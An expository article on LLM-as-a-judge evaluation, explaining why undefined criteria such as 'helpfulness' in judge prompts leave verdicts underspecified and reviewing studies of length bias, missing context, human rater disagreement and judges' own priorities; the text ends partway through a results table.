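# Why criteria such as "helpfulness" fail in prompts for AI judges, and how to write explicit ones

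## What a judge prompt is and where "helpfulness" came from

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write many answers that no simple program can mark. For example, there is no single right way to write a travel article or explain inflation. Paying people to mark such answers is slow and expensive, so since 2023 many researchers and developers have used another LLM instead. They call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model that does the marking is the judge.

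A general-purpose model can act as a judge without special training. It works from a judge prompt, which is all the text it receives: instructions, the user's question, the answer or answers to assess, and at least one criterion. A criterion is a quality or condition that the judge has to assess, such as accuracy or helpfulness. A rubric is either a written set of criteria or a description of what earns each score on a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to education. It defines a rubric's criteria as written in plain language, so that different markers can check each one separately and reach the same result.

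### How a judge works and what its verdicts are for

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method and described its two basic forms. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, which the paper calls single answer grading, the judge reads one answer and scores it, in this study from 1 to 10.

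Pairwise judging quickly becomes impractical as models are added, because six models make 15 pairs for every question and twenty make 190. A pointwise judge avoids this, but it sees only one answer at a time, so it may miss a small difference between two good answers. Its scores are also likely to shift more than pairwise preferences do when another model replaces the judge.

The most visible use of the verdicts is to compare models. MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' test, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Arena-Hard, described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A GPT-4 judge compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with a fixed baseline answer. A company can run the same procedure on two versions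 of its own product before deciding which to release.

Judges' verdicts are also used to train models. *FairJudge* (2026) names "preference-based alignment" alongside evaluation as a purpose of judging: developers collect preferences between answers and train a model to give the preferred kind. This training often uses a reward model, which gives each answer a number on its own. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, contrasts reward models with pairwise judges, which see both answers at once. Judges also do smaller jobs in model development. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) at the company Sakana AI created new models by merging old ones. They used one judge to discard new models that wrote gibberish and another to check that each new test task differed enough from the existing ones.

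A judge's errors matter more when its verdicts serve as the reward in training than when they are used to compare models. If a judge mistakes some feature for quality, it makes a ranking of models unreliable, but in training it teaches the model to produce that feature.

### "Helpful" as an instruction to people

Human raters were asked to pick "helpful" answers before the word appeared in any well-known judge prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic set out to build an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they are simple and memorable, but warned that they are "subtle and ambiguous". They explained briefly that a helpful assistant attempts the task "as concisely and efficiently as possible", asks for details it lacks, and ideally redirects a misguided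 request, for example by suggesting a better way to somebody who wants to build a website in assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own code. The people who compared answers in the team's chat window saw a much shorter instruction, to pick the most helpful and honest response.

OpenAI gave its raters more guidance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes the guide for the roughly 40 contractors who assessed the company's InstructGPT models. Under this guide, a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. The guide gives six examples, including using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and "Not giving overly long or rambling answers". In borderline cases, the contractors were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help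 them. They could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers recognized that even with a guide, the contractors could misjudge what a user wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves.

Anthropic's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), deliberately left "helpful" undefined. The researchers told crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses and added that lying is not helpful. They otherwise let the workers use their own intuitions, hoping that a diverse crowd would make up for the lack of a definition. They then used the workers' choices to train a model whose scores served as the reward for the assistant. When the researchers judged a sample of about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers in about 63% of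 cases, which they called poor.

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, and a second group, which had produced none of the training data, agreed in about 77%. These figures don't establish that the written definition caused the difference from Bai and colleagues' results, because OpenAI had screened its main group partly for agreement with its researchers, the tasks differed, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard.

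The difference in who judged the answers matters more here. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers rated answers to questions they had just written, so they knew what the answers were for. OpenAI's contractors judged answers to strangers' questions, with a guide and a chat room to make up for not having asked the questions themselves. Both groups therefore had more to go on than the word "helpful".

### The MT-Bench prompt

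The judge in MT-Bench had only the prompt. In the pairwise version, Zheng and colleagues put the following into it, in this order:

- a role, that of an impartial judge of two AI assistants' answers to a user's question;
- the task, which is to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better";
- the factors to consider, "such as the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" of the answers;
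- a procedure: compare the two answers and write a short explanation before the verdict;
- warnings against bias from the order of the answers, from their length and from the assistants' names;
- a fixed format for the verdict, followed by the question and the two answers.

The prompt does not define or weight any of the six factors, and the words "such as" leave room for others. It also does not describe the user, so a judge has only the question itself to indicate whether someone asking about the central bank is a pupil or an economist.

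Helpfulness also has an odd place in the list, beside relevance, accuracy and creativity, as if it were a separate quality. In discussing their study's limits, however, Zheng and colleagues treat those three as parts of helpfulness and regret having merged them into a single measure. A judge that took the list literally would have to work out what helpfulness covers beyond the other factors.

Askell and colleagues wanted concise answers, and OpenAI's guide counted rambling against an answer. The MT-Bench list omits brevity but includes depth and level of detail, which usually take more words. A few lines later, the prompt includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." A judge could follow both instructions by ignoring word count and rewarding detail, but it would still prefer the longer answer whenever the extra words add detail. Another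 judge could interpret the instruction about length as an order to discount detail that comes merely from writing more.

In an example that Zheng and colleagues use to show the effect of order, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, each time giving greater detail as the reason. A model's explanation need not reveal what produced its verdict, but the example shows that "detail" is loose enough to justify either ranking of the same pair.

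The pointwise version of the prompt lists the same six factors but omits the warning about length. It also doesn't describe what separates a 6 from an 8. This matters because the paper's MT-Bench scores for individual models, which are averages over 160 answers on the ten-point scale, came from pointwise prompts without that warning.

The pairwise wording is still in use. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff gave it to seven judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Their prompt came from CALM, a 2025 collection of tests for judge biases, and matches the 2023 text almost word for word, except that it has no option of a tie. Reusing an old prompt keeps new results comparable with earlier ones, but it also gives the same six undefined factors to judges far more capable than GPT-4 was. Chen and colleagues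 class MT-Bench as "holistic", their term for a single overall judgement not split into parts, and regard this kind of prompt more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a full example of one.

### Agreement and correlation

Almost every study of judges measures agreement, which is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of chosen human raters. Expressed as a share, agreement is the probability that the judge and a randomly picked rater make the same choice on a randomly picked question.

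In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people compare two answers and vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so their agreement with each other is 1/3. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people, so its agreement with them is 2/3. A judge that sides with the majority can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

This helps to explain the study's best-known result. With ties excluded, GPT-4 as a pairwise judge agreed with the human raters in 85% of cases on the first question of each MT-Bench pair, while the raters agreed with one another in 81%. Random choice would give 50% agreement. With ties included, the judge's agreement with the raters was 66% and the raters' agreement with one another was 63%, against 33% for random choice. A simple way to correct for chance is to divide the gain over chance by the largest possible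 gain, which gives the judge (85 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.70 without ties and about 0.49 with them.

High agreement does not show what the criterion means. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, worked from nearly the same wording as the judge, including the sentence about length. If the raters and the judge both prefer the longer answer for a poor reason, their agreement stays high. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models compared, from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models of very different strength.

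Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose a judge gives answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words scores of 5, 7, 6 and 8. In hundreds of words, the lengths differ from their average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The scores differ from theirs by −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the two deviations for each answer and adding the products gives 4. The squared deviations add up to 5 for the lengths and 5 for the scores, so the correlation is 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8. Researchers also use correlation to compare a judge's scores for a set of models with the scores those models get from human voters.

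### Why a correlation with length is not yet a bias

A perfectly fair judge could produce a correlation of 0.8 between length and score. Length bias means that an answer's length, rather than its quality, changes the verdict. If the question in the example had four parts, and the shortest answer dealt with one of them while the longest dealt with all four, a careful human marker might give the same scores. The longer answers might also have come from a stronger model that writes more and makes fewer mistakes, in which case length and score would rise together. And if the prompt lists level of detail among its factors, a judge that follows the prompt will tend to produce the correlation.

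A near-zero correlation between length and score doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, either. The judge could reward extra words in some answers and penalize them in others, and the two errors would cancel out. Testing for the bias requires changing an answer's length without changing its content, as Zheng and colleagues did on a small scale by adding repetition to lists.

AI judges have often favored longer answers, and there are three possible explanations. A criterion such as "helpfulness" may be so vague that a judge that doesn't know the prompt writer's purpose has to guess what it means, and length is an easy thing to go by. The judge may instead have preferences from training that affect its verdicts regardless of the prompt. Or longer answers may often be better, in which case the judge is right to prefer them.

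## The view that the criterion says too little for a reader without the author's context

According to the first explanation, a judge asked to pick the more helpful answer lacks information that even a more capable model would not have. The person who wrote the prompt usually knows who will read the answers, what those readers need and how a mistake would harm them. Colleagues on the same project know this too, so "helpful" works well enough among them, but a model given only that word has no way to know it.

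### What "helpful" leaves open

A criterion is underspecified if it fits several different rankings of the same answers, so that the reader has to supply what is missing. "Helpful" leaves at least six questions open:

- Whom should the answer help: the person asking, the company that runs the assistant, or somebody else?
- What does that person want to do with the answer?
- How much do they already know?
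- Which facts count as correct, and where can a reader look them up?
- What would an error cost, and is it worse than leaving something out?
- How long is too long?

The user's question rarely settles these points. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 questions sampled from five datasets that researchers use to test models. It classified 76% as open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would do, and 18% as missing essential information. Users often leave out details such as their expertise, location and profession, their reason for asking, and the length of answer they want.

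Splitting "helpful" into several named qualities does not solve the problem if those qualities can conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* with the question "How can I get to campus?" The first answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The second recommends a single option in no more than 12 words. The rubric has a pass-or-fail criterion for each of these four features, so each answer passes two. If the two criteria that the first answer passes are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second answer wins by the same margin.

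Pan and colleagues turn this into a general test. They give each criterion a score of +1 if the first answer is better on it, −1 if the second is better, and 0 if they are equal. They then multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add the products. The rubric supports a winner only if this sum has the same sign under every set of weights the rubric allows. In the campus example, the sum can be 0.40 or −0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer.

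They then gave GPT-6.1 Sol 200 pairs of answers with conflicts of this kind, each pair in both orders, and no rule for trade-offs. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgements, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption its choice depended on. It named no winner in the other 224, so a strong judge that is free to decline can often recognize that a rubric leaves a case undecided. Lukassen and colleagues' judges could not declare a tie. The researchers built the simple questions about numbers and units in this test to contain conflicts, so these rates do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

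### A refund question

The following example is constructed. A customer of a software company asks, "Can I still get a refund on my annual plan after 20 days?" Company policy allows refunds for 30 days. The judge has three answers to assess:

- Answer A: "Yes. Annual plans are refundable for 30 days."
- Answer B: "Yes. Annual plans are refundable for 30 days, so you have 10 days left. Go to Billing and choose Request refund. The money reaches your card within a week. Monthly plans are not refundable, but you can cancel them at any time."
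- Answer C: "Thank you for getting in touch, and I'm sorry the plan hasn't worked out. Annual plans come with a 14-day refund period, which starts on the day of purchase and gives you time to try every feature. Because you are now on day 20, that period has ended and we can't refund the payment. You can still switch off automatic renewal under Billing, and you will keep full access until the end of your year. If your needs have changed, our support team will gladly help you find a plan that suits you better."

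Suppose that everything in the answers is true except the 14-day limit and what C concludes from it. Four people who might have written the judge prompt would rank A and B in three different ways:

| What the author wants | Ranking of A and B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit a small chat window on a phone | A above B | The customer asked one question, and A settles it |
| Fewer follow-up messages to the support team | B above A | The customer's next question would be how to claim |
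| A check that the assistant knows the policy | Equal | Both give 30 days |
| Control over what the assistant promises | A above B | "Within a week" is one more promise for the company to keep |

Each of the four authors could sincerely write "choose the more helpful answer." A judge that prefers B has followed that prompt, but its choice is wrong for two of them, and a third did not want it to express a preference.

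All four authors would put C last, since it would cost the customer a refund. To see this, the judge needs to know that the limit is 30 days, and a definition of "helpful" would not include that fact, however exact its instructions about brevity and tone. The prompt therefore has to contain the company's policy as well as the author's choice between brevity and detail. Authors can always paste in the policy, but they sometimes discover what they want from an answer only while grading.

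### Why length is an easy stand-in

A judge that compares A with C without the refund policy sees 30 days in one answer and 14 in the other, both of which are plausible. Suppose the judge scores correctness and thoroughness from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and gives A 0.2 for thoroughness and C 0.9. If each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, C wins with a score of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47 for A. Once the judge has the policy, A scores 0.92 and C scores 0.09.

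These numbers illustrate the logic and do not describe what happens inside a model. Correctness has nine times the weight of thoroughness throughout, but thoroughness decides the first verdict because both answers are equally correct. Many features of an answer could decide a verdict in this way, but length is well suited to it because it is visible in every answer, takes no outside knowledge to assess, and tends to come with explanations, steps and courtesies that a reader could reasonably call helpful.

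*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a similar real case. An assistant was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, but it replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but found the error when it was also given the passages.

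Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large collection of labelled claims, with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the weakest judge with the source did far better than the strongest without it. They point out that the usual judge prompts have no place for the policy an assistant was meant to follow. A refund judge with such a prompt would be in the same position as the judges without the source text.

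A further experiment varied several inputs separately. The source text accounted for the whole gain in finding errors, while a statement of the requirements reduced false alarms the most. This matches the two gaps in the refund example. A judge needs the policy to catch C, and the author's requirements to avoid faulting A for brevity or B for detail.

Missing facts can also push a judge towards the wrong answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the identification number of a rental car. The researchers moved the source of the right value beyond the part of the record that the judge could see, and left a wrong value in view. Before the change, the four judges scored a right value above a wrong one between 92% and almost 100% of the time. Afterwards, they did so between 40% and 49%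 of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the judges recovered to above 98% when they were given the full record. These were fairly small or specialized models, and the task was narrow. The refund judge would face a similar problem if its prompt contained an old help page with a 14-day limit but not the current policy.

None of these experiments changed the length of the answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) comes closer. It tested 14 judges that can process both images and text, and they rejected wrong answers less often, by about 13 percentage points on average, when the answers came with a plausible explanation. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without any added text, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% of the time when the added text gave no support.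 Extra words therefore had a much larger effect when they seemed to justify the answer. C would gain more from explaining when the refund period starts and ends than from its opening apology, so a judge's preference for C would not by itself prove that the judge prefers longer answers.

### Ambiguity collapse

The author in the refund example knows which ranking is right, but for some criteria nobody has the authority to decide that. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model is given a word with several legitimate readings and picks one, without the discussion through which people would normally work out or contest the meaning.

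They distinguish two ways a word can be unclear. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as when "harmful" refers to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Helpful" is unclear in both ways. It may mean that an answer settles the reader's question or that it makes a follow-up question unnecessary. Even after an author chooses one of these meanings, there is no exact point at which useful detail becomes too much.

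Their example is OpenAI's judge, a model given a detailed rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. People from different political traditions understand some of the rubric's terms differently, such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", so the judge has to adopt one understanding to give a score. Defining these terms removes the ambiguity, but the judge still has to decide borderline cases.

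People settle on one reading all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often must do so to be of any use. But they see a difference, because one model applies the same reading to an enormous number of cases, its users tend to treat the result as final, and there is usually no identifiable person to appeal to. Agreement between judges would not reassure them, since it could make one reasonable reading look like the only one. Their paper argues conceptually, with examples, and does not measure how often judges settle on one reading. Pan and colleagues come closer to a measurement by counting the winners that judges named without stating an assumption, but their count covers conflicts between criteria, not contested words.

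A judge's explanation may not reveal how it interpreted the criterion. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled answers as written by, for example, a human or an expert. The labels shifted the verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead referred to clarity, fluency or completeness.

### Clinicians and judges in Rwanda

A study from Rwanda shows how far AI judges can differ from people with local knowledge, even when both have the same written rubric. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used questions from Rwandan community health workers and answers from five models and local clinicians. Six doctors from a district hospital rated 524 question-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. Five AI judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, received the full rubric, four examples of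 human scores and an instruction not to let length affect their scores.

The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude, the best judge, met this standard on four of the eleven criteria. Gemini gave higher scores than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 gave lower scores on eight. The standard compares typical scores, so even a judge that meets it may disagree with the clinicians about individual answers.

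Several criteria rely on knowledge the rubric does not contain. One is whether an answer takes account of "regional, cultural, and resource-specific factors" in Rwanda, which a doctor at the hospital can assess from daily work. Another is whether an answer avoids demographic bias. The judges gave almost every answer full marks for this, while the clinicians found bias in some. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the clinicians' "contextual clinical knowledge". They suggest that a prompt with Rwandan guidelines and information about local diseases might narrow it, but they did not test one.

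The gap may have other causes. The clinicians strongly preferred answers written by humans, more than any judge preferred answers from its own model family, so some of the gap may come from the clinicians. Most of the judges also favored length. Each increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 3.38 for Gemini and 2.57 for Claude, despite the instruction, against 1.20 for the clinicians. The factor for GPT-5 was also 1.20, yet its scores were still far from the clinicians', so a stronger preference for length can't explain the whole gap.

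Agreement between clinicians and judges can be much higher. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and a judge used the same structured framework to sort answers to questions from surgical patients into four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the answers, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.85. Sorting answers into four defined categories is easier than rating 11 qualities, so comparing the two results does not show how much the written framework contributed.

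### What happens when the judge knows the user

Malaviya and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly, using 1,881 questions that three models agreed were hard to answer well without more information. They wrote the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, up to ten per original question. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Model judges and people then compared answers from three pairs of models, with or without the context.

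In the cleanest comparison, the models answered without the context and only the judges received it. The answers were the same, so any change in the results came from what the judges knew. The table gives the percentage of wins for the first and second model in each pair, and the rest were ties.

| Models | Model judges, no context | Model judges, context | People, no context | People, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
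| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39, 53 | 54, 46 | 40, 49 | 41, 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 47, 47 | 45, 55 | 59, 38 | 46, 36 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 55, 39 | 47, 53 | 39, 54 | 37, 50 |

Context reversed the model judges' ranking in the first and third pairs and turned a near tie into a clear lead in the second. This is strong evidence that verdicts without context depended on something the judges had filled in themselves. The evidence that context made the verdicts better is weaker, because people's rankings never changed, and with context the model judges agreed with them about the winner in only one of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the model judges checked the answers against each item of context and so magnified small differences. People judged only 100 questions per pair, so their percentages are less certain.

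With context, the judges also agreed more with one another. The share of verdicts that matched the majority rose by 8 to 11 percentage points for model judges and by 3 to 5 points for people, though the rise for people was not statistically significant. In their written reasons, both groups referred to surface features, including style, tone and length, 5 to 7 points less often, and to matters such as correctness and relevance more often. This fits the idea that judges use length as a substitute for missing information, but the effect is modest and the only evidence for it is the written reasons.

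More capable models may be better at guessing what a user has left out. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) rewrote 653 questions that Korean internet users had asked about pictures, so that each stated what the user had left out. They tested models that answer questions, not judges. The rewriting raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 21% to 43%, while the larger GPT-5 gained less, from 48% to 58%. GPT-5 with web search still did slightly worse on the original questions than GPT-5 without search did on the rewritten ones. A strong judge might likewise infer that somebody who asks about a refund wants one, but it cannot infer an unpublished refund policy or whether the prompt's author prefers A to B.

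### Human raters also receive vague criteria

One objection is that people have long rated answers for "helpfulness" with little explanation. If they can do this successfully, the word's vagueness cannot be what causes AI judges to make mistakes.

But many human raters have more to go on than the word "helpfulness". OpenAI's contractors had their guide and chat room. The Rwandan clinicians met with a supervisor to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point, and the study dropped the few cases they could not resolve. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of human preferences between answers, the raters who judged code had guidelines that drew their attention to whether an answer contained enough comments. They mentioned length in 38% of their written reasons, compared with 31% for general questions, and the researchers think the guidelines were probably the cause.

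Even "correct" may need such a guideline. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), raters had to mark "December" wrong if the right answer was "December 20", and to accept accurate but unrequested detail. By contrast, the raters in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, tended to accept incomplete answers that were consistent with the facts, while the judge sometimes marked them wrong. A judge given only the word "correct" could not satisfy both groups of raters.

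*Beyond Case Law* also shows how much the right documents help human raters. Two of its authors rated the answers independently, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88. They did not need legal expertise because they had the official answer and the relevant law for every question.

Without such help, people often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared or scored the same answers. Raters preferred different answers in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, the researchers found that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an unclear task in 20% and 22%. In one case, a user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, and the question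 doesn't indicate which length the user wanted.

People still judge answers differently when the criteria are named separately. MultiPref's raters compared answers overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues counted an answer as the winner only if it was rated better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The winner contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when they used that rater's own ratings on the criteria, and in 28.8% when they used the average of three other people's ratings of the same answers.

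The objection is therefore right that people do not share a single meaning of "helpful". This supports the claim that the criterion is underspecified, but weakens the claim that the problem is limited to models. When several people rate each answer, their disagreement at least shows that something is missing from the criterion. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applies this idea to written policies, treating a policy as more ambiguous the more readers would disagree about which concrete actions comply with it.

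A single judge's verdicts give little sign of whether people disagree about a pair. Using the Arena-Hard prompt, Zhang and colleagues' judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people were divided and in 73% of those on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when people were divided (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

The form that raters fill in can hide human disagreement too. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters may reasonably disagree about an answer's helpfulness because of its length. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", a rater who finds both options reasonable has to pick one, and the record looks the same as a firm opinion. They recommend letting raters select every option they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" with instructions on when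 to use it. Otherwise, a rater who thought A and B equally good answers to the refund question would have to choose one, and a judge that chose the other would appear to be wrong.

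## The view that the judge brings its own priorities

Under the second explanation, adding what the prompt left out should stop the judge from guessing but would fix only part of the problem. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing, and its developers then train it to give some kinds of answers and avoid others. It may therefore start every judging task with a fixed idea of a good answer and apply that idea whichever quality the prompt names. In the refund example, such a judge could have the company's policy in its prompt and recognize that Answer C gives the wrong limit, yet still give C a decent score for accuracy because C is polite and thorough.

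One way to test this view is to give a judge separate definitions of correctness, style and conciseness. If the judge only lacked information, it should now be able to score each criterion independently. If it has its own priorities, the scores should still be correlated, and the overall verdict should reflect preferences that the prompt doesn't mention.

### Five criteria and one verdict

The best-known test of this kind comes from Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They call a judge's preference explicit if it comes from the instructions, and implicit if the judge applies it independently of the instructions or against them. To tell the two apart, they rewrote the Arena-Hard judge prompt around five criteria:

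- correctness: true statements, no typos, and every instruction followed;
- completeness: everything the intended reader needs in order to understand the answer;
- safety: no help with anything illegal or harmful;
- conciseness: no rambling or unnecessary detail;
- style: varied vocabulary and sentences and a friendly tone, without needless lists, generic introductions or stock summaries.

In a single reply, the judge compared two answers on each of five criteria, gave a short reason for each comparison, and then named an overall winner. Its instructions were to use only these criteria, keep them separate, and not favor longer answers or answers that resembled its own. The prompt gave no weights for the criteria, and the researchers thought a reader would expect them to count equally.

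They then correlated the tested models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. They concluded that the judges favor style and completeness and nearly ignore some of the other criteria.

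One result suggests that the judges did not score "style" as the prompt defined it. A small model with 8 billion parameters ranked above a version of GPT-4, although the researchers describe the small model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite". Such answers should score badly on a criterion that asks for a conversational tone and no formulaic writing. The style scores may have reflected the judges' overall preference for an answer.

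### What correlations across models can show

The correlations do not measure the weights a judge gives the criteria. Suppose four models have average scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for correctness, the same scores for style, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 for conciseness, because the better models write more. If a judge doubles the correctness score, adds the conciseness score and ignores style, the overall scores are 6, 7, 8 and 9. Style then has a correlation of 1 with the overall score although the judge ignores it, and conciseness has a correlation of −1 although the judge rewards it.

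The low figure for conciseness could therefore come from a judge that rewards brevity, if the concise answers came mostly from weaker models. The figure for safety is also hard to interpret. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, so differences in safety could explain little of the variation in overall scores, even if the judge severely marked down dangerous answers.

Feuer and colleagues also applied factor analysis to 12,000 single judgements by GPT-4o, looking for a few underlying quantities that could account for many related scores. Correctness, completeness and style each correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with one such quantity, which the researchers named "Quality". Correctness also correlated at 0.57 with a second quantity, so the judge sometimes treated accuracy as a separate matter. Conciseness was largely separate from "Quality". Correctness, completeness and style may have overlapped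 because the judge formed a general impression and reported it under three names, or because the accurate answers really were more complete and better written.

A year later, some of the same researchers again used five criteria on Arena-Hard in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025). This time the judges were two older OpenAI models and two models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The researchers then calculated how well the five scores predicted the overall verdict on the same pair of answers. The scores accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first, and 29% when it did.

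The variation in verdicts that the five rubric scores don't explain could come from priorities the rubric doesn't name or from inconsistency. The same scores accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the final ranking of models, which averages many verdicts. Averaging cancels most random errors but would preserve a steady preference unrelated to the five criteria, so inconsistency is the more likely source of most of the unexplained variation. However, a ranking has only one data point per model and is much easier to fit than thousands of verdicts. This test would also miss a hidden preference that rises and falls with the five scores.

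### Wrong, short and sarcastic answers

Deliberately changing answers gives better evidence of what causes a judge's scores. Feuer and colleagues took all the answers from their top-scoring model, changed one aspect at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They measured the loss as the percentage by which the model's score fell.

| Change to every answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
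| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic, jeering tone | 96% |

The researchers take this to mean that the judge penalizes unusual style too heavily and factual errors too lightly. They note that sarcasm makes an answer only slightly less helpful, while a false statement seriously violates honesty.

However, the four changes differ greatly in size. In the published example, a user asks for help with a chatbot that answers questions from two types of file, and the answer is a long plan with headings and lists. The wrong version changes one line to recommend inconsistent formatting for the data. The sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line. The compressed version also loses content, because the instructions for making it included removing "helpful tips" and all code comments. A judge that followed the five criteria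 exactly would score the compressed version higher for conciseness and lower for completeness, so the 63% loss does not isolate the effect of length as a padding experiment can.

The small loss for wrong facts also has two possible causes. The judge may have noticed the error and given it little weight, or it may have missed the error because it had no source to check the answer against. Only the first would reflect the judge's priorities. In the second case, the judge lacks information it needs, as the refund judge does without the policy.

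### Damage to one quality that lowers other scores

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, controlled the damage to the texts more tightly and gave the judge the source text. (NLG is natural language generation, the automatic writing of text.) They began by observing that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of news summaries correlated with one another much more strongly than human experts' scores did. Its score for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same quality.

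The researchers defined 11 criteria, from fluency to an overall score, and devised 18 ways to damage a text, each aimed at one quality. They applied these to 1,000 short texts, mainly summaries and paraphrases. In one summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet, and his friend Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple. The damage to grammar misspells some words. The damage to factual consistency leaves the grammar intact but has Brian recommend Apple and warn against Samsung. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which scores each kind of damage should affect. When they were given the most detailed definitions, their answers matched the design in 94.4% of cases.

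The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell, on a scale from 1 to 5, for four of the 18 kinds.

| Damage | Score it was aimed at | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar: 3.65 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Facts that contradict the source | Non-contradiction: 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 |
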